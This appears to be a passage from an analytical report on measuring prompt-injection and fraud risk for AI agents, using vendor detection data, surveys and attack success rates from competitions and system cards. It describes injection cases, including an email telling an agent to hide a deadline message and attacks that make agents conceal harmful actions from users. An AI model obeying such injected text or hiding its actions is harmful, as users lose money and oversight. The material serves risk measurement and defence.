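The negative rate in the last row means the inputs contradict each other. A detector with 98% specificity flags 2% of harmless conversations, so it could not have flagged only 1% of all conversations, except by chance in a small sample. A low flagged rate is therefore some evidence of high specificity.

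Sensitivity matters much less than specificity when attacks are rare. With specificity at 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 95% only lowers the estimated true rate from 0.84% to 0.53%. The retailer should therefore spend most of its checking time on harmless conversations. If its staff checked 1,000 of them and found five false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.2%. With 500 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations, the range would narrow to between 0.57% and 0.69%.

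The medical example in Edwards and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

The formula fails if a detector flags harmless inputs as often as attacks, because the denominator is then zero. The detector that caught 87% of manipulated CVs may have been close to this point, because fewer than one in 100 of its flags were correct. If about 1% of the sample was manipulated, as in the full collection, the detector must have flagged at least 87% of all the CVs, so its flags were almost useless for telling manipulated CVs from harmless ones.

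The sensitivity and specificity must also hold for the inputs being counted. A filter that rarely misjudges short customer messages may raise many false alarms on long web pages, so the retailer can't just copy both numbers from a vendor's product sheet.

### When harmless agents set off the alarms

A detector's specificity can fall when the harmless activity around it changes, even if the detector itself stays the same. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, gives an example. Analysts used seven days of June data from Windows computers running the company's security software to see which rules fired on actions started by AI coding agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. They counted each computer once per rule, however many times the rule fired.

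Among the rules that block an action, those against stealing passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2% of the hits, and those against running suspicious code for 28.8%. A hit on a credential rule does not necessarily mean that someone tried to steal a password. The most common credential rule fires when a program decrypts the login data stored in a browser. In one case, the analysts traced the alarm to GStack, an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser, and judged the activity almost certainly harmless. They still think the rule should have fired, since a thief would do the same thing.

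Another 4.1% of the hits came from a feature that activates when a computer appears to be under attack. In every such case the analysts examined, an agent had tried to run a program with a low reputation score in the company's records, and none of the programs appeared malicious. A program can score low only because few computers have run it, which is true of any program an agent has just written.

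One harmless task can also produce a string of detections. Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. The security software blocked it, so Codex tried several variations of the command and then a second tool, which the software also blocked. Counting each blocked action as an attack would give at least five attacks in about ten minutes.

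Some cases stay unclear even after an analyst reviews them. In one, Cursor tried to put a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at start-up, and the analysts could not confirm why without seeing the script. Anyone measuring the rule's specificity would have to count this case as an attack, count it as harmless or leave it out.

Sophos has tightened a detection rule that was over five years old because agents format some commands in a way that attackers once used to disguise theirs. The change removes false alarms, but counts from before and after it can't be compared directly, since a fall in detections wouldn't show that attacks had fallen. The company calls its data "a first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift is not yet large. It gives percentages of hits but not the number of computers, so readers can't calculate how often agents cause false alarms.

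The agent in Case B could have the same effect if it ran on its users' own computers and used their logged-in browser sessions. If it triggered a rule for detecting credential theft on 1% of 500,000 computers, security vendors would record password theft on 5,000 computers where none had occurred.

### Changed coverage and repeated counting

Detections also rise when a vendor watches more people, as happened when Gen more than doubled the number of users with protection against government impostors. Dividing by the number of customers doesn't always correct for this. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers in January, each facing two attacks a month. By June, 500 online shops have joined, each facing 20 attacks a month. The monthly total has risen sixfold, from 2,000 to 12,000, and the average per customer has risen fourfold, although the original customers still face two attacks each. The vendor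 would see that nothing had changed for them only by comparing the same customers in both months.

Counts from threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists of internet addresses, files and other traces that someone has linked to attacks, often change sharply. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 43 lists of addresses in 2016 with the same lists about two years later. The number of new entries per day had risen in 21 lists, fallen in 15 and changed by less than 20% in seven. One list had grown 13-fold, while another had shrunk by over 90%. All the lists covered the same internet, so much of the change probably reflects how people compiled them.

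A new product can have the same effect. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) looked at the feeds of two leading commercial vendors and linked two jumps in volume to one vendor introducing new types of report. That vendor had published many of the related entries at once.

Repeated counting also inflates totals. ISC2's *why misinformation in cybersecurity has real consequences* (2026), a commentary from a professional body for security staff, points out that a single ransomware campaign can hit thousands of computers, each of which adds to a vendor's detections. Sometimes the repetition is purely clerical, as with one list in the study by Li and colleagues that reposted all its old entries at the end of every month. Over 64% of that list's addresses appeared seven times in the data.

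Counting each message separately is sometimes right. If a fraudster in Case A sends the same text through 400 accounts, any of the 400 attempts could cost the retailer a refund, so all of them belong in the expected loss. But they all result from one person's decision, and next year he may send none or 4,000.

### Who ends up in the sample

A vendor's customers are not a random sample of companies. Firms that have just been attacked have more reason to buy protection, as do banks and others with a lot to lose. Surveys have the same problem if victims are more likely to respond than non-victims. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) shows that when victims are rare, the estimated rate is roughly the true rate times the victims' response rate divided by the non-victims' response rate.

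Suppose 2% of consumers have lost money through an AI agent. If half of these victims answer a survey but only 10% of other people do, victims will make up about 9% of respondents. Florêncio and Herley believe something like this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as studies that didn't rely on surveys.

The bias can also go the other way. Criminals may avoid well-protected firms, so a vendor's customers might see fewer attacks than unprotected firms do. Without data from non-customers, an analyst can't tell which effect is larger.

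### A few large losses set the average

The ONS figures showed that the average loss, L, depends heavily on a few victims. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In the same Gartner survey, the median loss was $200 and the mean $857. Florêncio and Herley examined a year in which the complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed to law enforcement had a median loss of $575 and a mean of $5,580.

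They model such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α). The worst-hit fraction P of victims then bears a share W of all losses:

**W = P^((α − 2) / (α − 1))**

Losses are more concentrated the closer α is to 2. The gap between mean and median in Gartner's survey implies an α of about 2.13. At that value, the 1% of victims with the largest losses (P = 0.01) bore about 59% of the total (W = 0.01^(0.13/1.13)). The same kind of gap in the FBI's data implies that 1% of victims bore 78% of the losses.

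Even large surveys contain very few of these victims. Gartner's 2006 survey of 4,000 people found about 128 phishing victims, so the top 1% of them was one person. A Javelin survey, also of 4,000 people, found only about three.

Suppose 99% of successful attacks in Case B cost the user $50 and the other 1% cost $20,000, so the true average loss, L, is about $250. An analyst who studies 50 successful attacks has a 61% chance of finding no large losses and reporting an average of $50. One large loss in the sample raises the average to $449, and more would raise it further, so no sample of 50 can give an average close to $250.

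A mistaken or invented answer can distort a survey's loss estimate as much as a real large loss can. In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total. The FTC threw out two answers from its 2006 identity theft survey that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate. Such errors push totals upwards because reported losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit. The FTC's estimate of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion two years later, then jumped to $54 billion in 2008, and the crime itself is unlikely to have changed that much.

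Wrong survey answers also distort counts of victims, just as false alarms distort counts of detections. If one in 1,000 users has had an agent make a payment they didn't ask for, and 1% of the others mistakenly report one, a survey of 10,000 users will contain about 10 real victims and 100 false ones. The survey question has a specificity of 99%, which is too low to measure anything so rare.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that people should ignore any loss estimate without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are, and that nobody should trust the cybercrime surveys then available. That seems right for the surveys' totals and averages, but one absurd answer barely moves a median. The surveys they criticise are also nearly 20 years old. The ONS's loss bands at least show how many victims lost large sums. In Case A, the refund limit stops extreme values from distorting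 estimates of refund losses, but not estimates of losses from redirected parcels.

### Why rises get published

A rise in attacks is better for a vendor's sales than a fall. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on whether threat intelligence is worth its cost, found that vendors had sponsored much of that research. It warns that vendors may choose measures that suit them, but adds that this doesn't necessarily make their data wrong.

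A vendor that tracks many types of attack can almost always find a real increase in at least one of them to use in a headline. If it tracks 20 types, and each is equally likely to rise or fall in a given quarter independently of the others, the chance that all 20 fall is about one in a million.

*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) examined 24 industry reports from 22 vendors on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which computers flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Even the most detailed reports didn't explain clearly how the vendor identified an attack. Many switched between absolute numbers and percentages depending on the message, and some used numbers chosen to convince readers that attacks were increasing. The message was less clear when the data suggested a decrease. The researchers also warn that what technical staff write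 may be changed for marketing reasons.

Some vendors did report declines. F5 reported 9.7% fewer attacks in total, Netscout reported a 17% drop in one major type, and Arelion described a "dramatic" reduction. Netscout and Arelion both credited an industry campaign against forged internet addresses, so a decline can also be good publicity. The incentive probably has more effect on which figures vendors highlight than on the figures themselves.

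### Industry and academic counts of denial-of-service attacks

Hiesgen and colleagues then compared ten data sets from January 2019 to mid-2023. Their team included employees of Netscout and Akamai, which sell DDoS protection, and this gave the academics unusual access to the vendors' counts. Five data sets covered direct attacks, in which the attacker's computers send traffic straight to the target, and five covered reflection attacks, in which the attacker bounces traffic off other people's servers. Netscout, Akamai and a European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other, provided data on both kinds. Two honeypots supplied the rest of the reflection data, and the rest of the direct-attack data came from two "network telescopes", large blocks of unused internet addresses that receive stray replies from computers under attack.

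The vendors did not want to reveal absolute numbers, so the researchers divided every weekly count by the typical count in that source's first 15 weeks. This let them compare trends but not levels. They did not adjust for growth in traffic or customers.

Direct attacks rose over the full period in four of the five sources but fell slightly at Akamai. Netscout's weekly counts had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.39 with those of the telescopes and the exchange, on a scale where 1 means two series always rise and fall together. After smoothing, Akamai's series tended to move in the opposite direction to the exchange's, with a correlation of −0.45. The researchers suspect that this is due to Akamai's customers, who must own a block of internet addresses that Akamai can reroute through its own network. An analyst with only Akamai's data would have reported a different trend from the other sources,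 even with no mistake in the analysis.

Agreement was better for reflection attacks. Pairwise correlations were mostly between 0.17 and 0.59, and all five sources showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021. A big change that appears in such different sources is probably real. Smaller changes were less reliable, and even the two honeypots showed opposite trends in 2023.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each honeypot defines an attack. One treats a pause of 15 minutes as the end of an attack, while the other waits for 60. If an attacker stops for half an hour and starts again, the first records two attacks and the second records one. Earlier research that the team cites found that such choices changed the number of targets by 15% to 45%. Companies that count prompt injections face the same choice when a user sends a hostile message, leaves and comes back to send another.

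The researchers also checked whether different sources recorded the same victims. The honeypots and telescopes recorded 28.5 million targets in total, counting an internet address once for each day on which an attack began. Only 0.55% appeared in all four sources. The overlap is low partly because honeypots and telescopes detect different types of attack, and few targets suffered both. But the two honeypots detect the same type, and one shared only 57% of its targets with the other.

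### How little threat feeds overlap

Studies of threat-intelligence feeds have also found little overlap between lists. Li and colleagues collected 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of malicious files between December 2017 and July 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning (probing other computers for weak points), 73% appeared on only one list, as did 88% of those listed for password guessing and over 97% of those in the other four categories.

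A network telescope had recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning lists together contained just 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that had contacted over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the lists covered only about 10%. The telescope had recorded 85% of the addresses on the lists, so most entries were probably right. The lists therefore had few obvious false alarms but extremely low sensitivity. Some of the false alarms could still be disruptive. Various lists included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, and a company that blocked every listed address would have cut its own staff off from those services.

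Expensive feeds do not overlap much either. Bouwman and colleagues got access to two leading vendors' data through an internship at one of their customers. Feeds in that part of the market cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries for a group appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of entry. The highest overlap for any group was 21%. When an entry appeared in both, the vendors published it over a month apart on average, though this average is based on just 44 entries.

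Low overlap could mean that each vendor sees a small part of a large total, or that the vendors watch different targets. If two vendors each list 1,000 of a group's addresses at random and 30 are on both lists, the group has about 33,000 addresses (1,000 × 1,000 / 30), and each vendor knows about 3% of them. But vendors don't sample at random. If one mainly protects European banks and the other American hospitals, their lists may hardly overlap even if the total is small.

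More recent checks also find little overlap between sources. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared ATT&CK and Malpedia, two public catalogues of hacking groups and their methods. The two catalogues share only 522 of the web addresses they cite for reports, or 3.2% of the combined total. Only 0.5% of the downloaded files were identical, but this test is very strict, since a single changed character makes two copies of a report count as different. *TIBlender* (2026) collected signs of attacks from social media in several languages and found that each of six public feeds lacked 83.0% to 99.6% of them. The feeds may therefore miss many attacks, though some of these signs could be absent because they are wrong.

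All of these checks cover older kinds of attack, whose definitions companies have had years to agree on. Counts of attacks on AI agents are unlikely to be more consistent, because vendors haven't settled whether to count prompts, pages or sessions.

### What vendors can see

The comparison of DDoS counts also shows the best reason to use vendor data, which is its wider coverage. Netscout receives statistics from over 500 internet providers and 1,500 other organisations, far more than any university could persuade to take part. When the academics sent their lists of targets to the vendors for matching, their four sources together had recorded only 23% of the targets in Netscout's baseline data and 33% of those in Akamai's. The baseline data excluded Netscout's less severe alerts, so the missed attacks weren't trivial.

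The advantage may be even larger for AI agents, because scans of the public web can't reach the chats and emails that a vendor filters for its customers.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) also supports the use of vendor material. It compared sources of public warnings for operators of systems such as power grids, and estimated that major vendors' free research contributed 29.6 percentage points of coverage. Without the vendors, the best single source was US-CERT, an American government alert service, at 27.8%. The study did not test paid feeds. The overlap between commercial vendors was only 2.5% to 4.0%, so nearly everything in a second feed would be new to someone who had only the first. The study mistakenly cites this overlap as a sign that paid feeds would add little.

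Pooling data from many contributors can reveal new attacks early. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared threat data during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the community added website addresses to its blocklist, existing services had already detected 58.4% of them overall but only 25.1% of those related to Covid, so the community often identified this new kind of fraud first.

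Vendors also publish quickly. Sophos described its June data in July, while the academic comparison of DDoS attacks appeared in November 2024 with data that ended in mid-2023. The evidence that vendors issue individual warnings quickly is weaker, because there were delays of a month between the two commercial feeds.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about coverage. They preferred a short, well-chosen list to a long one full of false alarms, and used vendors' reports to understand attackers and inform decisions. A feed can therefore be worth buying even if it is useless for estimating a rate.

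### Which uses hold up

| Use of a published figure | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|
| Learning which attacks to test an agent against | Yes, if the vendor describes the case in enough detail |
| Following a trend | Yes, within one sensor whose rules, customers and definitions stay the same |
| Inferring a trend across the internet | Only if several independent sources show the same large change |
| Comparing the number of attacks at two vendors | No, because they count different events among different customers |
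| Adding up several vendors' counts | No, because the sum includes some attacks twice and still misses others |
| Taking an average loss from a survey | Only with a median, the number of victims and some check on the largest claims |

If a sensor stays the same, its false alarms largely cancel out when an analyst subtracts one period's rate from another's. Suppose the filter in Case A flags 0.5% of conversations in March and 1% in September, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7% in both months. The true rate rises from 0.25% to 0.88%, or 0.63 percentage points. If the specificity is 99.9% instead, the true rate rises from 0.50% to 1.13%, the same increase. The retailer can therefore estimate that it faces about 12,500 more attempts a year at September's rate than at March's, without knowing the exact specificity.

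The ratio is less reliable. Detections doubled in this example, but true attempts rose 3.5-fold assuming the lower specificity and 2.25-fold assuming the higher one. A sensor that produces many false alarms can therefore make growth look slower than it is, even if the sensor itself hasn't changed.

A rise in flagged conversations indicates a rise in attacks only if the filter's specificity stays the same. If specificity had fallen from 99.7% to 99.2% over the summer, perhaps because customers had begun pasting in longer messages, the share of conversations flagged would have risen from 0.5% to 1% with no increase in attacks.

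## From attempted to successful attacks

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the attack success rate, s. Published values of s range from zero to over 90%, and differences between models explain only part of that range. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, illustrates this because testers attacked it in several ways.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked the model about 12,000 times and succeeded in 0.5% of tries. The Decoder reports that single tries against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark of very strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition.

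| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One try by a competitor, counting only attacks hidden from the user | 0.5% |
| The same, counting every harmful action | About 2% |
| Replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition | 2.5% |
| One try on Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| Up to 10 tries on the benchmark | 33.6% |
| Up to 100 tries on the benchmark | 63% |

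All six figures may be right, but choosing one for Case B without checking what it measures could make the estimate wrong by a factor of more than 100.

### What a test has to fix

An attack's success rate depends on the whole set-up, so a usable test report specifies the model and its version, the tools and safeguards around it, what the attacker knows and can do, how many tries the attacker gets, and what counts as success.

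Safeguards alone can make attacks much less likely to succeed. VentureBeat describes a test from Anthropic's system card of 5 February 2026, a developer's report on how it tested a model. Within 200 tries, attackers got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that disagreements about how well a defence works often stem from different assumptions about the attacker. The paper makes what it calls the standard assumptions, that the attacker knows the defences and keeps adjusting the attack text, and that the user is trustworthy. These suit Case B, where the danger comes from web pages. In Case A the user is the most likely attacker, so a rate measured under these assumptions would leave out the main threat.

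How much text an attacker can write also matters. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker, on 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. Gray Swan placed hostile text only where a malicious stranger could reasonably put it and where text of any length would fit. A shop that cuts off reviews at 500 characters gives an attacker much less room. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade may be worse at attacking other companies' models, which would make them look safer than they are.

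If a tester changes the model and adds a filter at the same time, either could explain a fall in s. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time and uses an adaptive attacker.

Some headline figures can be mistaken for success rates. "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document", from Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), refers to a review of 100 agents in use. The 11% is a share of agents, whereas s is a share of attempts. A share of agents depends on how many attacks each agent faced, just as the share of organisations affected in a vendor's report depends on how many attacks each organisation faced.

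### The public competition

The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The main results cover 37 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen for a user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

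The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real criminal would usually lack. But they got only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and say the rates don't measure how often real attacks happen.

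After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tested models are now several generations old, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Competitors saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions is 12.8%, four times the rate among all attempts. The rate among all attempts applies to an attacker who has to use every text he writes. A criminal with his own copy of the browsing agent in Case B could test his texts in private and publish only the promising ones, so the rate among submissions may be closer to what users would face.

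In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 24% of the harmful actions passed that check, so the agent must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. In Case B, a payment the user didn't ask for is a success for the attacker even if the agent mentions it afterwards. The company should therefore use the rate for all harmful actions, and reduce L if users who notice a payment can cancel it.

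Success rates also varied by the kind of task. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents using tools, 3.1% against those operating a screen and 2.5% against those writing code. But Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a screen (1.1%) than when using tools (0.6%), as was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%). An average over all three kinds of task could therefore be too low for a browsing agent that works by clicking.

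### Instructions from real web pages

The competitors wrote their attacks for particular scenarios. Khodayari and colleagues tested how models respond to injections already on the web. They randomly picked 100 different injections from those they had found, with one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked by hand whether each answer followed the page's injected instruction.

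| Format of the page | Share of trials in which the model obeyed | Share in which the model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the most dangerous format because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. HTML gives the model the comment tags or styling that hide a sentence, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

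The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because these formats are long and overflowed some models' input limits. Excluding the trials that overflowed raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. The true gap may be smaller, because overflows were most common among small models, which also followed the attacks' instructions most often.

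Small models obeyed 8.0% of the plain-text instructions, while the other groups obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, obeyed in only five of 800 trials across all formats, or 0.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.5%. These models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. Models that recognised an injection still obeyed it in six trials, for example by switching to German.

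Three features of the design matter for Case B. First, the models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so following an instruction usually meant producing an odd answer. A model that does this might still refuse to send money. Second, each distinct instruction was equally likely to be selected, whether it appeared on one page or 1,000, but an agent would encounter the common ones far more often. Third, software that reduces a page to plain text normally discards its headers and comments, so some of the plain-text trials may have contained no instruction. If so, 3.9% is too low for instructions that do reach the model.

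In a smaller test of finished products, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* gave twelve consumer assistants a link to a page with a hidden instruction and checked the results in server logs. One assistant obeyed the instruction and three warned the user. One in twelve is 8%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%.

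### Results in system cards

The most recent figures come from developers themselves, and they have improved quickly. Anthropic reported that none of its attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

The true value of s could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If it were 2.3%, a test of this size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no successes. With 500 attempts a year, the agents in Case B could suffer anywhere from zero to about 12 successful attacks, even if real attacks were exactly like the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings,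 and the same caution applies here.

The 2.0% can't be used as s for one page read either, because it is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 0.13% of the time. If instead nearly any attack worked in 2% of the scenarios, a single try would succeed close to 2% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones (0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 2.0% come from different tests, so they don't show which company's model is safer.

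The 0.01% figure would probably be far too low for the retailer in Case A, because it measures how often a user's message overrides the operator's instructions. The earlier definition of an attempt in Case A also includes lies, which can succeed without overriding anything. If the retailer's rules tell the assistant to refund missing parcels, a customer who falsely claims that his parcel never arrived can get a refund from a model that follows its rules perfectly.

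For Google's models, the best evidence comes from outside testers. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon seems much harder to attack successfully. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on this model. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim implies that the model had resisted the other published tests until somebody wrote new attacks.

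According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released two newer models on 9 November, so an agent that runs on either needs a new value of s.

### What repetition does

A low success rate per try gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

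**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The average number of successes is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The average is the right figure if every success costs money, as with repeated false refunds. If the first success does all the harm, as when a thief takes over an account, the right figure is the 39%.

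In the formula, a and s must also use the same unit. In Case A, an attempt is a conversation, and a determined fraudster might send 20 messages in one. If each message had a 0.5% chance of success, he would succeed in 9.5% of his conversations. If the retailer counted conversations as attempts but used the success rate per message, its estimate of successful frauds would be about a twentieth of the correct figure.

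Real attack attempts are rarely independent. In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, for example, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases within 10 attempts and in 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in ten has a success rate of 5% per try and the other nine are immune. The average is still 0.5% per try, but 100 tries will almost certainly break the weak scenario. The chance of success in a scenario picked at random is then about 10%, instead of the 39% it would be if every scenario had the average rate.

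The competition results fit this explanation. Opus 4.5 faced 12,000 tries across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the tries had been spread evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Competitors didn't spread their tries evenly, which accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a criminal can look for the weakest scenario and keep exploiting it. For a company, the average attack success rate over all scenarios matters less than the rate for the agent's most easily abused tool.

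Attacks that succeed once also tend to succeed again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. An attacker who has found a text that works may therefore have a 50% chance of success on the next try instead of 0.5%. For the same reason, if 10,000 of the agents in Case B read the same hostile page, it will probably fail on nearly all of them or work on thousands, rather than work on about 50.

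### Why fixed tests give low rates

Many published success rates come from a fixed list of attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker, such a list measures resistance only to existing attacks, and tests with adaptive attackers have repeatedly overturned such results. *AutoPI* recommends stating the number of tries behind every rate and reports its own success rates for different numbers of tries.

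An adaptive attacker does better than a fixed list of attacks because he can learn from each failure. If the agent ignores an instruction in a product review, he can reword it, move it or choose a less conspicuous goal. A fixed list doesn't change in response to what the agent does. It also becomes less informative over time, since developers can train new models to resist the attacks on it. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This should make those models safer, but a good score on the same attacks next year would be weaker evidence of resistance to new attacks.

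Results from a fixed list of attacks also depend on which model the attacks were first collected against. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Testing a strong model with attacks collected against a weak one will therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

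One person's discovery can also spread widely. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios (four of them from a trial round) and on nine models. One competitor wrote every version. Unskilled attackers could buy or copy such a template and suddenly become more successful.

### Separate rates for common and skilled attacks

The instructions already on the web succeeded against closed-source models in 0.6% of trials, and most of these instructions had nothing to do with money. Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. No single value of s describes both groups, so a company should use a separate number of attempts and success rate for each.

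The agents in Case B might encounter 500 ordinary web pages a year that contain instructions to make a payment, which is the higher of the two guesses from the web scans. Suppose 0.5% of those attacks succeed. Suppose also that criminals use search manipulation to bring the agents to purpose-built pages 10,000 times a year, as in the earlier example, and that the attack succeeds on 5% of those visits.

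| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | s | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, copied from elsewhere | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Skilled, aimed at this agent | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Both together | 10,500 | 4.8% | 502.5 |

The combined rate of 4.8% gives the right total this year. If copied instructions tripled to 1,500 next year, it would predict 48 more thefts, but only five more would occur. If skilled attacks increased instead, it would predict slightly too few thefts, because those attacks already dominate the average.

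The second row is mostly guesswork, because the web scans don't count visits to purpose-built pages. The 5% is close to Gray Swan's result for a single strong attack on a model that is now a year old. Newer models resist attacks better, which is a reason to use a lower figure. But a criminal who tests his page on his own copy of the agent before publishing it could have a success rate several times higher than 5% until the company notices and blocks the page. A company that can't decide between a lower and a higher figure should calculate the loss with both.

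Case A needs a similar division. Customers who copy a trick from a forum will mostly fail against a current model. People who know the retailer's refund policy and tell a plausible lie may succeed often without technical skill. They probably need a third row.

### Limiting the loss when the model is fooled

A company can lower its losses without making the model harder to manipulate. The Frontier Model Forum lists several controls that work outside the model, including giving an agent only the access it needs, running it in an isolated environment and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. Ordinary software enforces most of these limits, so text that manipulates the model can't remove them.

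Removing a tool has the largest effect. If the assistant in Case A can't change delivery addresses, s for parcels redirected through the assistant is zero, whatever a fraudster writes. If the order system shows the assistant only the logged-in customer's orders, someone who manipulates the model can still see only his own. An impostor with a customer's stolen password could see her orders, but he would have to steal another password for each new victim.

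A refund cap reduces L instead. Suppose fraudsters fool the assistant 40 times a year and would claim $400 each time. The retailer loses $16,000 a year without a cap and $4,000 with a cap of $100 per refund. That saving disappears if every fraudster claims four refunds.

Asking the user to confirm a payment can stop an attack after the model has been fooled. If skilled attacks fool the browsing agent in Case B 5% of the time, and users approve one in five of the resulting payments, s falls to 1%. Reducing L for the same confirmations would count their benefit twice. The confirmation also has to show the payee and amount from the payment form itself, because a fooled agent's own description of the payment is unreliable. Most scenarios in the competition required the agent's final reply to hide the attack, and thousands of attacks met that condition.

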